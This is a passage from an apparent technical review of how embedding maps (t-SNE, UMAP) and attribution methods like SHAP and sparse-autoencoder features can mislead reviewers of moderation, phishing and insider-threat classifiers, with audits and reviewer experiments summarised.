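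Such maps may be more useful for searching a large set of texts than for explaining why one text was flagged. Roberts and colleagues hid one manipulated sentence, a negative review with a random web address added to confuse the classifier, among 5,000 film review sentences. They searched the largest pale region of the DeepView map, and the fifth sentence they opened was the manipulated one. They ran only one trial and didn't compare this method with sorting the sentences by the classifier's uncertainty, which requires no map.

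## Proofs and tests of the clusters seen in embedding maps

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that islands of dots on a t-SNE map do not imply clusters in the data, though a reviewer who sees two islands will probably assume that a gap also separates the two groups of embeddings. Earlier theory supports the converse. According to *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), t-SNE provably shows the true clusters if all distances within a cluster are about the same and distances between clusters are much larger.

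### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE starts by turning distances into the probabilities p(j|i). Each is a fraction, with exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) as the numerator and the sum of these terms over all other texts as the denominator, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between texts i and j. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). It multiplies every term in the denominator by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The probabilities stay the same for any σᵢ, and the perplexity setting therefore selects the same σᵢ as before. The rest of the algorithm uses only these probabilities, so the possible maps don't change either.

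Suppose messages in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and messages in different clusters are 3 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each makes them 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76. Messages in the other cluster were three times as far away as those in the same cluster and are now only 0.4% further away, but t-SNE can still show the same two separate clusters.

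Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, and the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.004. They prove that for any clustered dataset and any smaller positive silhouette score, there is an "impostor" dataset with that score and exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. Even a perfectly separated map, with a score of 1, can come from data with a score barely above zero.

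They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances by a common factor, added 1 to each, and constructed points with the resulting distances. Maps of the two datasets were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker. The order of the distances was the same in both datasets. A map can therefore correctly show which message is nearest to a flagged one without showing that it is hardly nearer than the rest.

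An impostor of n texts may need n − 1 dimensions. A standard BERT embedding has 768, so within those dimensions the theorem guarantees an impostor only for maps of up to 769 texts. Many teams also run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality. But in tests on 1,000 artificial points, Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from inputs with very different cluster strengths.

Fine-tuning usually separates the flagged class from the rest, so the main gap on a classifier's map is often real. The proofs cast more doubt on the gap's apparent width and on the small clusters within a class. A team can check both by computing silhouette scores on the embeddings rather than on the map.

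t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can also be useful. In many dimensions, random noise adds roughly such a constant, so t-SNE can reveal real clusters that the noise would otherwise hide, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge.

### Small changes, added points and outliers

The same proof implies that any map t-SNE can produce may also come from points that are almost equally far from one another. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% at most, and t-SNE drew strikingly different maps depending on the changes. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that when points are exactly equidistant, the best layout by t-SNE's own measure puts them all on a single spot. Any clusters on the 200-point maps therefore reflect differences of about 1%.

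Adding one point can also erase clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two islands. When they added a point at the average of all the others, the islands disappeared, while a PCA map hardly changed. This happens because points in so many dimensions lie closer to the centre than to each other. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's centre. If the clusters are close together, the centre of the whole dataset is not much further away. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most other points, and t-SNE pulls them toward it.

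They repeated this with RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points between the clusters could halve the map's silhouette score for the topics. These points were artificial vectors rather than embeddings of real articles, so it is unclear how often ordinary messages would have this effect, though messages that mix several topics might.

Adding 1,100 points far from the articles did not weaken the topic clusters, because t-SNE drew those outliers close to the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove that in large datasets, t-SNE can't place one point farther from all the others than about 3.3 times the others' diameter on the map, however remote that point is in the original data. In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. In a table of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the legitimate transactions,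 while PCA kept them mostly apart.

Bergam and colleagues report experiments on UMAP but no proofs. UMAP drew similar islands for the cells and their impostor, though in different positions, and it was very unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. Adding a single point disrupted the map less than with t-SNE, but adding several could still change the shape of the clusters. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually left them at the edge. A message unlike any known violation could therefore appear in the middle of a cluster of violations on a UMAP map.

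*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that UMAP does approximately the same thing as spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a network into groups. This may explain why UMAP's maps emphasise groups.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Since both methods involve random choices, an analyst might run the software several times and trust whatever stays the same. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tests this idea by running UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. The maps' stability varied greatly between datasets. For one set of points arranged in circles, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts using the same data and settings could count different numbers of clusters.

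The opposite problem occurred with points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which forms a single cloud without subgroups. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, but it showed dense and sparse patches that the distribution doesn't have, probably because every run used the same sample, including its accidental clumps. Repeating the run with a new random seed tests the layout, not whether a pattern would appear in another sample.

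The study therefore recommends changing the data slightly before each run, either by adding noise or by leaving out some points, and then plotting each dot's median position across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches with little effect on average map quality, but larger amounts made the maps worse at preserving local neighbourhoods. A team that maps messages could draw a fresh sample for each run instead of adding noise, which can create embeddings that no message would have.

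The study also draws an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves between runs. If the ellipse around a flagged message overlapped both a harmless cluster and a cluster of violations, a reviewer would know not to rely much on the message's position.

### Errors in the neighbour graph and in the layout

When a map fails to show an expected cluster, the software may have linked the wrong texts as neighbours, or it may have linked the right ones and then placed them badly. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate these errors by scoring the links before the software draws a map. For a text i with a known label,

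precision = weight of i's links to texts with its label / weight of all i's links

recall = T / (T + M)

T is the number of texts with i's label that i links to directly. M is the number of texts with i's label that i can't reach even through a chain of such texts. A stricter version of recall counts every text with i's label as missing unless i links to it directly.

One test of these measures used three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into fragments. Both measures were perfect at perplexities between 5 and 68. Precision fell to 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and to 0.37 at 149, where most of the link weight joined points from different clusters. A team could use these measures to choose a perplexity without drawing dozens of maps.

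The measures can also reveal a false split. In data on nerve fibres in the brain, UMAP drew one class as two pieces with another class between them. The split class had very high recall, so the links connected it as a whole and the layout must have split it. A second run with the same settings kept it in one piece. Some of its points had lower precision because they were also linked to the other class, so the two classes really were close.

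This approach needs labels, and labels don't always correspond to clusters. In recordings of human movement, for instance, six labelled activities formed about three groups. Precision and recall also can't detect the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. t-SNE computes identical link weights for a dataset and its impostor, so both get the same scores, and only the original distances distinguish them.

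Saidi and colleagues offer a way to find false splits without labels. In a neighbour graph, a link between two separate groups usually acts as a bridge, because the texts at its two ends share few neighbours. Their distance measure lengthens paths that cross such bridges. If two texts are still close by this measure, a gap between them on the map is probably false.

### What maps are good for

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed defence of embedding maps. Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's creators, is among its 21 authors. The paper compares maps to microscopes because both reveal things that people then have to investigate. People have used maps to find clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and wrong labels and duplicated samples in other datasets.

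Anyone can check some findings from an embedding map by reading the messages. If a message labelled harmless sits in the middle of a cluster of violations, a review team might read it and find that the label is wrong. A very tight cluster might turn out to be one scam message that dozens of accounts copied with small changes.

These uses depend mainly on local neighbourhoods, which t-SNE and UMAP try to preserve. One common quality measure is the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that remain among its ten nearest on the map. Another is the correlation between original distances and map distances. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting such measures when an argument relies heavily on a map. They add that quality can vary across a map, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular dot is in the right place.

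De Bodt and colleagues also advise against several common habits. They say analysts should not run clustering or classification on the two map coordinates, should independently test any pattern they notice, and should tell readers that the distances between clusters on the map may mean nothing. They concede that researchers still need better ways to confirm that a visible cluster exists in the original space.

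Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and 8 who study the methods. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, cluster density or class separation. Developers who present a t-SNE map as evidence that a classifier separates harmful messages from harmless ones are using it to judge class separation. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Some interviewees thought that t-SNE and UMAP were "immune to criticism".

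Jeon and colleagues' view of outliers seems to conflict with the proof that t-SNE cannot show extreme ones. This is probably partly because they also count points whose cluster membership is uncertain as outliers, and such points can be visible at a cluster's edge. For a message far from all others, the proof and the fraud example are better guides, and a team should look for such messages in the original space.

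Warnings alone have not changed practice much. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections to confirm ideas as well as to explore data. The statistician Rafael Irizarry went further than most critics in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (2024), though he too calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration.

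### Elongated shapes in fraudulent job advertisements

Ahmed and colleagues mapped job advertisements with t-SNE and found that the fraudulent posts form long, continuous bands. They suggest that the frauds may lie along a spectrum of scam templates, with gradual transitions between related types. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the map doesn't test it.

The way they prepared the data could also produce such bands. They created synthetic frauds with ADASYN, which places each one between two similar real frauds. A string of these points can look like a gradual transition even if no scammer wrote an intermediate advertisement. Their setting of 0.4 frauds, real and synthetic combined, per genuine post would add about 5,900 synthetic frauds to the 866 real ones. They don't state whether the map includes the synthetic frauds. Their training also pulled the frauds towards a common centre, and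 t-SNE may have stretched or joined groups. De Bodt and colleagues advise analysts to investigate unusually elongated shapes, which can come from errors in preparing the data.

A better test would use only real posts that the model had not seen in training, and the full 16-number embeddings instead of the map:

1. Link each fraudulent post to its nearest neighbours and choose a post at one end of a supposed band.
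2. Measure how far every other post is from it along the links.
3. Ask people who have not seen the map to rate how closely each post resembles the scam templates at the two ends.
4. Check whether the ratings change gradually with distance along the links, and whether the correlation is much stronger than after randomly shuffling the ratings.

If there is a spectrum, posts in the middle should mix features of both templates, without unusually large distances between successive posts. Separate templates would produce a sudden change in the ratings and a wide gap in the embeddings. The team should then repeat the test with the word vectors that Ahmed and colleagues fed into their network, because a gradual change that appeared only in the 16-number embeddings might come from the training.

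### A user close to confirmed offenders

Suppose a platform represents each user by the average embedding of their messages and plots all users with t-SNE. One user's dot lies at the edge of a cluster of confirmed offenders. A reviewer could easily take this as evidence against the user.

The user may not be close to the offenders in the original embedding. Li and Mossel prove that, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, any map of limited size gives nearly every dot a close neighbour that was not close originally. This holds for every projection method, including PCA and UMAP, because thousands of points can all be far apart in hundreds of dimensions, but a flat map has no room to keep them apart. Real embeddings have more structure than random points, so the problem is probably less severe for them, but the map doesn't show which dots have false neighbours.

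The user may also be only slightly closer to the offenders than to anyone else. Let the nearest offender be 10 units away in the original space and the nearest harmless user 10.2 units away, while offenders are typically 4 units from each other. If the perplexity setting leads to σ = 1 for this user, t-SNE gives the offender

exp((10.2² − 10²) / 2) ≈ 7.5

times as much closeness as the harmless user. A difference of 2% in distance can therefore be enough to pull the dot towards the offenders. The original distances suggest instead that this user is unusual and resembles neither group closely. Someone who writes in a language that is rare on the platform might be in this position.

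A list of the user's nearest neighbours in the original space should therefore include the distances. It should also give the typical distance between offenders, so the reviewer can tell whether 10 units is close.

Even real closeness has to be compared with outcomes. If 40 other accounts are at least as close to the offenders and reviewers have confirmed violations by 10 of them, accounts this close have a violation rate of about 25%. That figure is useful only if the reviewers judged those accounts by their messages, without seeing the map. If they treated closeness to the cluster as evidence, their verdicts would make the map look more accurate than it is.

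## Audits of detectors that flag people or their messages

To detect insider threats, workers who misuse their access to files or systems, an employer can train a language model on records of ordinary working days and flag the days that the model predicts badly. In November 2026, Angdembay published an audit of such detectors. They are anomaly detectors rather than classifiers, and their explanations point to patterns inside the model instead of words, so the audit doesn't test SHAP, but it does follow a flag on a person from the score to the explanation and the test of that explanation.

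### How a day at work becomes a score

Most of the data come from CERT, a simulation of an organisation's activity logs with scripted cases of misuse. The main detector is Qwen3-8B, a decoder that Angdembay fine-tuned on the days of workers with no recorded misuse. The text for each day starts with profile fields, which give the date, the worker's place in the organisation and some simulated personality traits. Behaviour fields then give the number of computer sessions and counts of the worker's actions in each.

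The model goes through this text and gives a probability to each next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.) The day's score is the mean over its T tokens:

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Researchers often judge such scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen day of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The usual version pools the normal days of all workers, but an analyst reviewing one worker needs to know which of that worker's days stand out. Angdembay therefore also compared each insider's days of misuse with the same person's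 normal days, and averaged the results over 70 insiders.

| Tokens counted in the score | AUROC, all workers pooled | AUROC within each worker |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The model and its predictions are the same in every row. Leaving the profile tokens out of the average raised the within-worker AUROC from 0.684 to 0.851 and improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

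### A score that is partly about the worker

Profile fields can distort the score. Suppose two workers have identical days, each recorded as 60 behaviour tokens that average 1 nat, and each record also has 40 profile tokens. If one worker's profile is unusual and its tokens average 3 nats, that worker's day scores 1.8. If the other worker's profile tokens average 1 nat, that day scores 1.0, and the difference is due entirely to the profiles.

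The profile can also put one person's days in the wrong order. If the first worker has a busier and stranger day, with 360 behaviour tokens that average 1.2 nats, the score is (40 × 3 + 360 × 1.2) / 400 = 1.38. This is lower than 1.8 because the hard-to-predict profile now makes up a smaller share of the text. These numbers are invented, but this dilution may be one reason the profile tokens hurt the ranking within workers.

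Profile tokens are left out of the score but remain in the input, so they can still affect it. Angdembay tested their influence with a counterfactual edit, giving each of the 1,362 days of misuse another worker's profile and keeping the behaviour unchanged. The surprisal of the same behaviour tokens rose by 0.154 nats on average in the fine-tuned model and hardly changed in the original Qwen model. Fine-tuning had therefore made the model's predictions of behaviour depend on the worker's profile. This can be legitimate, since a system administrator's normal day would look odd for an accountant. Still, analysts should know that the same actions could get a different score if someone else had done them.

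### Features that change with the comparison group

The score shows which tokens were hard to predict, but not what the model relied on. To find out, Angdembay used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Xie and Al-Moubayed applied to GPT-2. The autoencoder used 8,192 features to describe what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, with at most four active at any token. The explanation consisted of the five features whose activity on days of misuse most exceeded their activity in a comparison group without insiders.

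These five features may not describe insider behaviour in general. In a smaller simulated dataset, with five insiders and 73 days of misuse, much of the selection changed when Angdembay used a different comparison group or gave each insider equal weight. The original features were active on only 14 of the 73 days, all from two insiders. Features chosen by comparing each insider with themselves and weighting all insiders equally were active on 39 days, across all five insiders. But a single insider accounted for 78% to 94% of the difference used to select them, and for two of the five insiders these features were more active on normal days than on days of misuse. In the main dataset, one worker accounted for 83% of the activity of one of the five features among the insiders used to choose it, so that feature may describe one person's habits.

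Angdembay then set the five features to zero inside the model. On days of misuse, this raised the surprisal of the behaviour tokens by 0.0044 nats, while removing five other features that were often active barely raised it. The model therefore used the chosen features. But the rise was 0.0046 nats smaller on days of misuse than on matched normal days (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0094), so the features seem to help predict office work in general. The effect was also about 35 times smaller than the effect of swapping the profile, although a swap changes much more of the input.

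An earlier analysis in the same project seemed to show that copying feature values from innocent workers' days into an insider's day "repaired" the model's predictions. With corrected data and a control, copying in innocent workers' values led to worse predictions than copying in values from other insiders.

### The tipping radius

To attribute a change in the score to particular features, a researcher must compare removing them with a control edit that disturbs the model about as much but leaves those features alone. Angdembay uses the edit closest to the removal among those that leave the features alone. Closeness depends on how much weight each neuron gets. One standard rule weights all neurons equally, and another measures each neuron's change relative to its typical size.

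A small change in how the neurons are weighted can change the measured effect. Suppose removing the features raises the surprisal by 10 units, while control A raises it by 4 and control B by 10. A differs from the removal only in the first neuron, by 1, and B only in the second, by 1.05. With equal weights, the squared distances are 1 and about 1.10, so A is the closest control and the features' measured effect is 10 − 4 = 6 units. If the first neuron's weight rises by 11%, A's squared distance becomes 1.11, so B is the closest control and the measured effect is zero.

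The tipping radius estimates how far the weights must move before the effect disappears:

r* = 2|θ| / Σ |cⱼ|

θ is the effect, and cⱼ is how fast it changes with the logarithm of neuron j's weight. A small radius means the result is fragile. Because the formula assumes that the effect changes linearly, Angdembay also rebuilt the controls with the new weights and reran the models.

In 33 of 34 runs across seven language models, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard rules. Moving the weights by that distance removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size moved the effect by at most 11% in most runs, and by up to 27.5% in a few detectors whose effects were small or uncertain. Someone who checked the result with a few random weightings would therefore have concluded that it was solid.

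The measured effects could still be correct. The damaging weights have to be chosen with the outcome in view, and among thousands of neurons some combination of small changes will often add up. Whether 18% is small also depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of weights. On a second scale, the change needed ranged from 6.5% to 141% of the distance between the standard rules. The result is mainly a reason to choose the rule before seeing the outcome and to publish the radius with it, as Angdembay recommends.

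There is less evidence about real detectors than the figure of 33 out of 34 suggests. Only eight runs used models trained to find anomalies, while the other 26 used general language models on logs or web pages. Counting each run under both standard rules gives 68 results. The effect clearly disappeared in 52 of these, but only two of the 52 came from trained detectors, mostly because the other detectors' effects were too uncertain to tell. One Gemma-based detector needed a change of 74% to 93% of the distance.

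Most of the logs were simulated too. Angdembay used real logs only to test the tipping radius, and these came from a competition with 24 participants and from logins at a national laboratory. The audit involved no analysts, so it doesn't show whether any of this information would change what they do with an alert.

### Moderation services that reveal only a score

Customers of a commercial moderation service can run SHAP on its model because SHAP needs only the service's outputs, but they can't remove features from the model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, a toxicity service from the Google affiliate Jigsaw. They sent more than five million queries in 2024, over a million of them for SHAP.

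The audit applied SHAP only to the services' mistakes on two datasets, and replaced words with BERT's mask token. But it lists a BERT-based model for only one of the five services. For a service built on a different kind of model, that token is presumably an unusual string of characters, so the attributions could partly measure how the model reacts to it.

The attributions suggested that names of groups cause false alarms. On ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written statements about minorities, the five tokens that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 tokens named a group. In hate speech that the services missed, the highlighted words were often pleasant, such as "lucky" and "health".

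Two of the researchers also sorted 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by cause. They blamed a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence for 6% of Perspective's false alarms and 27% of Microsoft's. But they used the SHAP highlights to decide on the cause, so these figures don't independently confirm the attributions. The audit also has no SHAP results for correct flags, where "gay" and "muslim" might well rank just as high because hateful statements usually name their target.

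Hartmann and colleagues got better evidence from a separate experiment, in which they replaced the name of a minority with that of a corresponding majority in about 35,000 sentences and compared the scores. On both sets of sentences, every service gave higher scores to terms for LGBTQIA+ people than to their counterparts. For "gay" the difference averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latin American people often lowered the score. Amazon's service also gave higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. These results confirm part of what SHAP suggested, but they give less support to the paper's headline example, the word "black", because swapping terms for Black people changed the scores only slightly.

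Google's results are harder to reconcile. Its service wrongly flagged up to 99% of the harmless ToxiGen statements about some groups, yet Hartmann and colleagues found little effect from swapping "Muslim" for a majority term, where they had expected a large one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms. The discrepancy may also arise because SHAP compares a group's name with a mask, while a swap compares it with another group's name. If Google's service gives high scores to any religious group's name, swapping one for another would make little difference. Consistent with this, "Christians" was among the top five tokens for Google's false alarms on the other dataset.

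These findings describe the services as they were in 2024. Researchers can repeat the audit on Perspective only until December 31, 2026, the API's last day according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### When the texts differ between groups

Comparing error rates between groups can mislead auditors if the test texts also differ. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) avoids this by filling each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups. It tested four language models that classify hate speech from a prompt, without fine-tuning. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Comparing only identical templates reduced the excess for Black people to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false alarms contained slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed,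 which the test set includes only for some groups.

Hy4 Preview also missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

Wang and Song also checked the models' written explanations. DeepSeek's explanation for not flagging "I have so much disdain for these women" was that the statement didn't target a protected characteristic. When "trans people" replaced "women", DeepSeek flagged the sentence, and its stated reason was the protected group. If the model had lacked the information that sex is protected, adding a definition that lists sex to the prompt should have closed the gap. Doing so lowered the gap from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Hy4, and neither change was statistically significant. The stated reasons help reveal the inconsistency, but they don't seem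 to identify its cause.

### A phishing classifier and a security newsletter

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to find out why classifiers miss fraudulent and unwanted email. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral to answer "SPAM" or "LEGIT". The best was a Gemma model trained on office emails from the energy company Enron, the more varied SpamAssassin collection, and recent phishing messages. It scored 0.91 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

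One of the classifier's errors was accepting a computer security newsletter that the dataset labels as spam. Partition SHAP showed that "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the answer towards "LEGIT", while "FREE" and "SPONSOR" pushed it more weakly the other way. From a few examples like this, Bobe and colleagues conclude that the model treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy, and they call this rule the direct cause of its main type of failure.

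The attributions don't show that the classifier learned to treat formal style as a sign of a genuine email. "Security" and "Industry News" are topics as much as they are style, and a model could have learned that emails on these topics are usually genuine. Someone could separate the two by running the classifier on a chatty version of the newsletter that keeps the same topics and on a formal email about something else, but Bobe and colleagues report no such test. They also describe the training data inconsistently, tracing the rule to the formal style of the Enron emails but elsewhere calling the same emails "saturated with informal content", such as forwarded jokes and chain letters.

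They did make controlled edits for a different purpose. They added one suspicious feature to a legitimate email, such as a generic greeting or a link to a bare numerical address, and looked at how the model's attention changed. One attention head, which they call a "Suspicious Link Detector", linked the word "here" to the numerical address. This shows that the head's attention pattern responds to such links, but showing that the head affects the answer would require switching it off or copying its values between runs, as Eshuijs and colleagues did for actors' names. The result also doesn't bear on the claim about formal style.

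Wrong labels further complicate the diagnosis. The SpamAssassin collection labels a classic advance-fee scam as legitimate, and the classifier was right to reject it. Bobe and colleagues used the Gemma classifier to check the labels in all three collections, and its confident predictions contradicted 9,834 of 54,743 labels (18%). They acknowledge that people would need to check these cases. Until then, an explanation of an apparent error may actually explain a correct answer. Some readers would probably let the security newsletter through as well.

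### A classifier for harmful comments

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. The model classified 94% of the test comments correctly, but only 7.9% of them were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have reached 92%. The model caught 196 toxic comments, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 others, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

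The study compared SHAP with integrated gradients on selected comments that the classifier labeled confidently. For correct flags, SHAP gave high scores to a few open insults. For false alarms, it often highlighted a single negative or political word. Integrated gradients spread the scores more widely, and gave fairly high scores to "to" and "http" in one harmless comment. Dhara and Sheth take the wider spread as a sign that integrated gradients capture more context. But the two methods explain the same model using different baselines, so the spread may come from the method.

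They didn't test these readings by changing any comments, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure faithfulness. In one case, the classifier flagged a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". If the word "deplorable" alone caused the flag, replacing it with "ordinary" should remove the flag. If the score stayed high, the sarcasm or Clinton's name would be more likely causes. This test would take two runs of the classifier.

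Agreement between attribution methods does not rule out artifacts of the training data. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) introduces a Bengali classifier for hatred of men, trained on texts that GPT-4.1 wrote. SHAP and LIME highlighted the same top tokens, but the paper warns that these may partly reflect GPT-4.1's writing habits. Only tests on real comments could show whether they do.

### Do false alarms look different?

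SHAP explanations of false alarms may not have a recognisable pattern that would let a reviewer dismiss them quickly, because SHAP computes its attributions from the classifier's scores and never uses the correct label. Suppose a classifier gives a score of −3 when every word is hidden, and a score of 2 to both a harmful message and a harmless one. The attributions for each message add up to 5. False alarms may have lower scores on average, and therefore smaller totals, but the reviewer can already see the score. Any further difference would have to be in how SHAP divides the total among the words.

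*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compared two classifiers that flag biased sentences in news articles. The average size of a word's SHAP value was larger for false alarms than for correct flags in the first classifier, but smaller in the second. Ghosh concludes that the first classifier's internal evidence is stronger for its mistakes than for its correct answers.

That conclusion seems too strong. The comparison covers only 37 false alarms for the first classifier and 12 for the second. It also ignores the sign of the attributions, and some of the largest in the first classifier's false alarms, those for "said" and "tuesday", counted against a flag. Large values that partly cancel out are not strong evidence. Sentence length could also matter, because a short sentence divides the total attribution among fewer words. Ghosh found that the two classifiers' errors differed significantly,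 but the test compared their predictions, not their explanations.

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* measured how strongly SHAP values concentrate on a few features in tabular data on card transactions. The top three features accounted for about 54% of the total size of the attributions in correct alerts and 55% in false ones. The study concludes that investigators shouldn't rely on SHAP patterns to tell the two apart. Dhara and Sheth, by contrast, describe attributions as more concentrated in false alarms than in correct flags, but they give no measurements, and a few words also dominate their SHAP example of a correct flag.

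*Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports that SHAP highlights formal, structured vocabulary when detectors of machine-written text mistake human encyclopedia articles for AI output. A reviewer who expects AI to write formally could take these words as convincing evidence. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) examined a detector that uses measured properties of a text rather than a fine-tuned language model. The detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts. Its two most important features were the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses, neither of which would show up as a highlighted word.

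An explanation can still help a reviewer spot a false alarm when the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks. If "gay" has the highest attribution score in a neutral sentence about a wedding, a reviewer can see that it is a bad reason for a flag. The reviewer reaches that judgement by reading the message, with little help from the pattern of scores.

Teams can also look for the causes of false alarms by comparing error rates, without using attributions. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) did this for language models that label toxic comments. Anthropic's Haiku wrongly flagged 12.1% of harmless comments without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 50.9% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. For Detoxify, a fine-tuned classifier, it more than tripled, from 2.6% to 8.4%. The pattern for the language models held among comments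 of similar length, and among those that no rater had considered toxic.

A list of top words might not have revealed this, because a common word can get a small attribution score in each comment and still push many borderline comments over the threshold. But comments that address someone directly may differ from others in ways besides the word "you". Replacing "you" with a name in the same comments and rerunning the classifier would show how much of the rise comes from that word.

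## Experiments with people who review flagged cases

To test whether explanations help reviewers make better decisions, researchers give people similar cases with and without explanations and compare their mistakes. These experiments are needed because tests of faithfulness don't measure the effect on reviewers' decisions. Only a few of the experiments use text, so some of the evidence has to come from tabular data.

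### Highlighted words and a toxicity model's mistakes

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports an experiment in which 480 crowdworkers read comments from Wikipedia discussions and guessed what share of people would call each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The correct answers came from 108 other workers, who had rated the same comments. Some participants also saw a model's prediction, highlights on the words behind it, or both.

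The researchers chose comments that the model often got wrong. It normally picks the right quarter for 86% of comments, but it did so for only 37.5% of these. When a model is accurate, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often. On these comments, an explanation benefits people only if it helps them reject wrong predictions and keep right ones.

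| Shown with the comment | Correct answers | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlights to the prediction left accuracy unchanged, in an experiment designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The highlights saved about two seconds per comment, which cancelled the time people lost reconciling the prediction with their own opinion.

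The model's predictions also influenced participants. They agreed with the model on 43% of comments when they couldn't see its prediction and on 53.5% when they could, even though the instructions warned them that it was unreliable. Seeing the prediction made them more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it enough. Highlights made almost no difference to how often participants agreed with the model (53.3%).

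When participants saw highlights without a prediction, they missed more toxic comments and wrongly labeled fewer harmless ones as toxic. Both changes were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. A platform that worries most about missed threats would be worse off, even though overall accuracy barely changed. When participants also saw the prediction, the shift went in the same direction but was small enough to be due to chance.

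Unfaithful highlights probably don't explain the lack of benefit. The model, an older kind of network rather than a fine-tuned language model, first selected some words and then made its prediction from those words alone, so the highlights showed everything that the prediction step used. Participants did about as well (51.8%) with highlights that came from a plain list of toxic words and didn't depend on the model's prediction. However, the model classified about half of the comments as harmless and highlighted little or nothing in them, which made it hard to tell the versions apart.

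### Explanations of the message instead of the model

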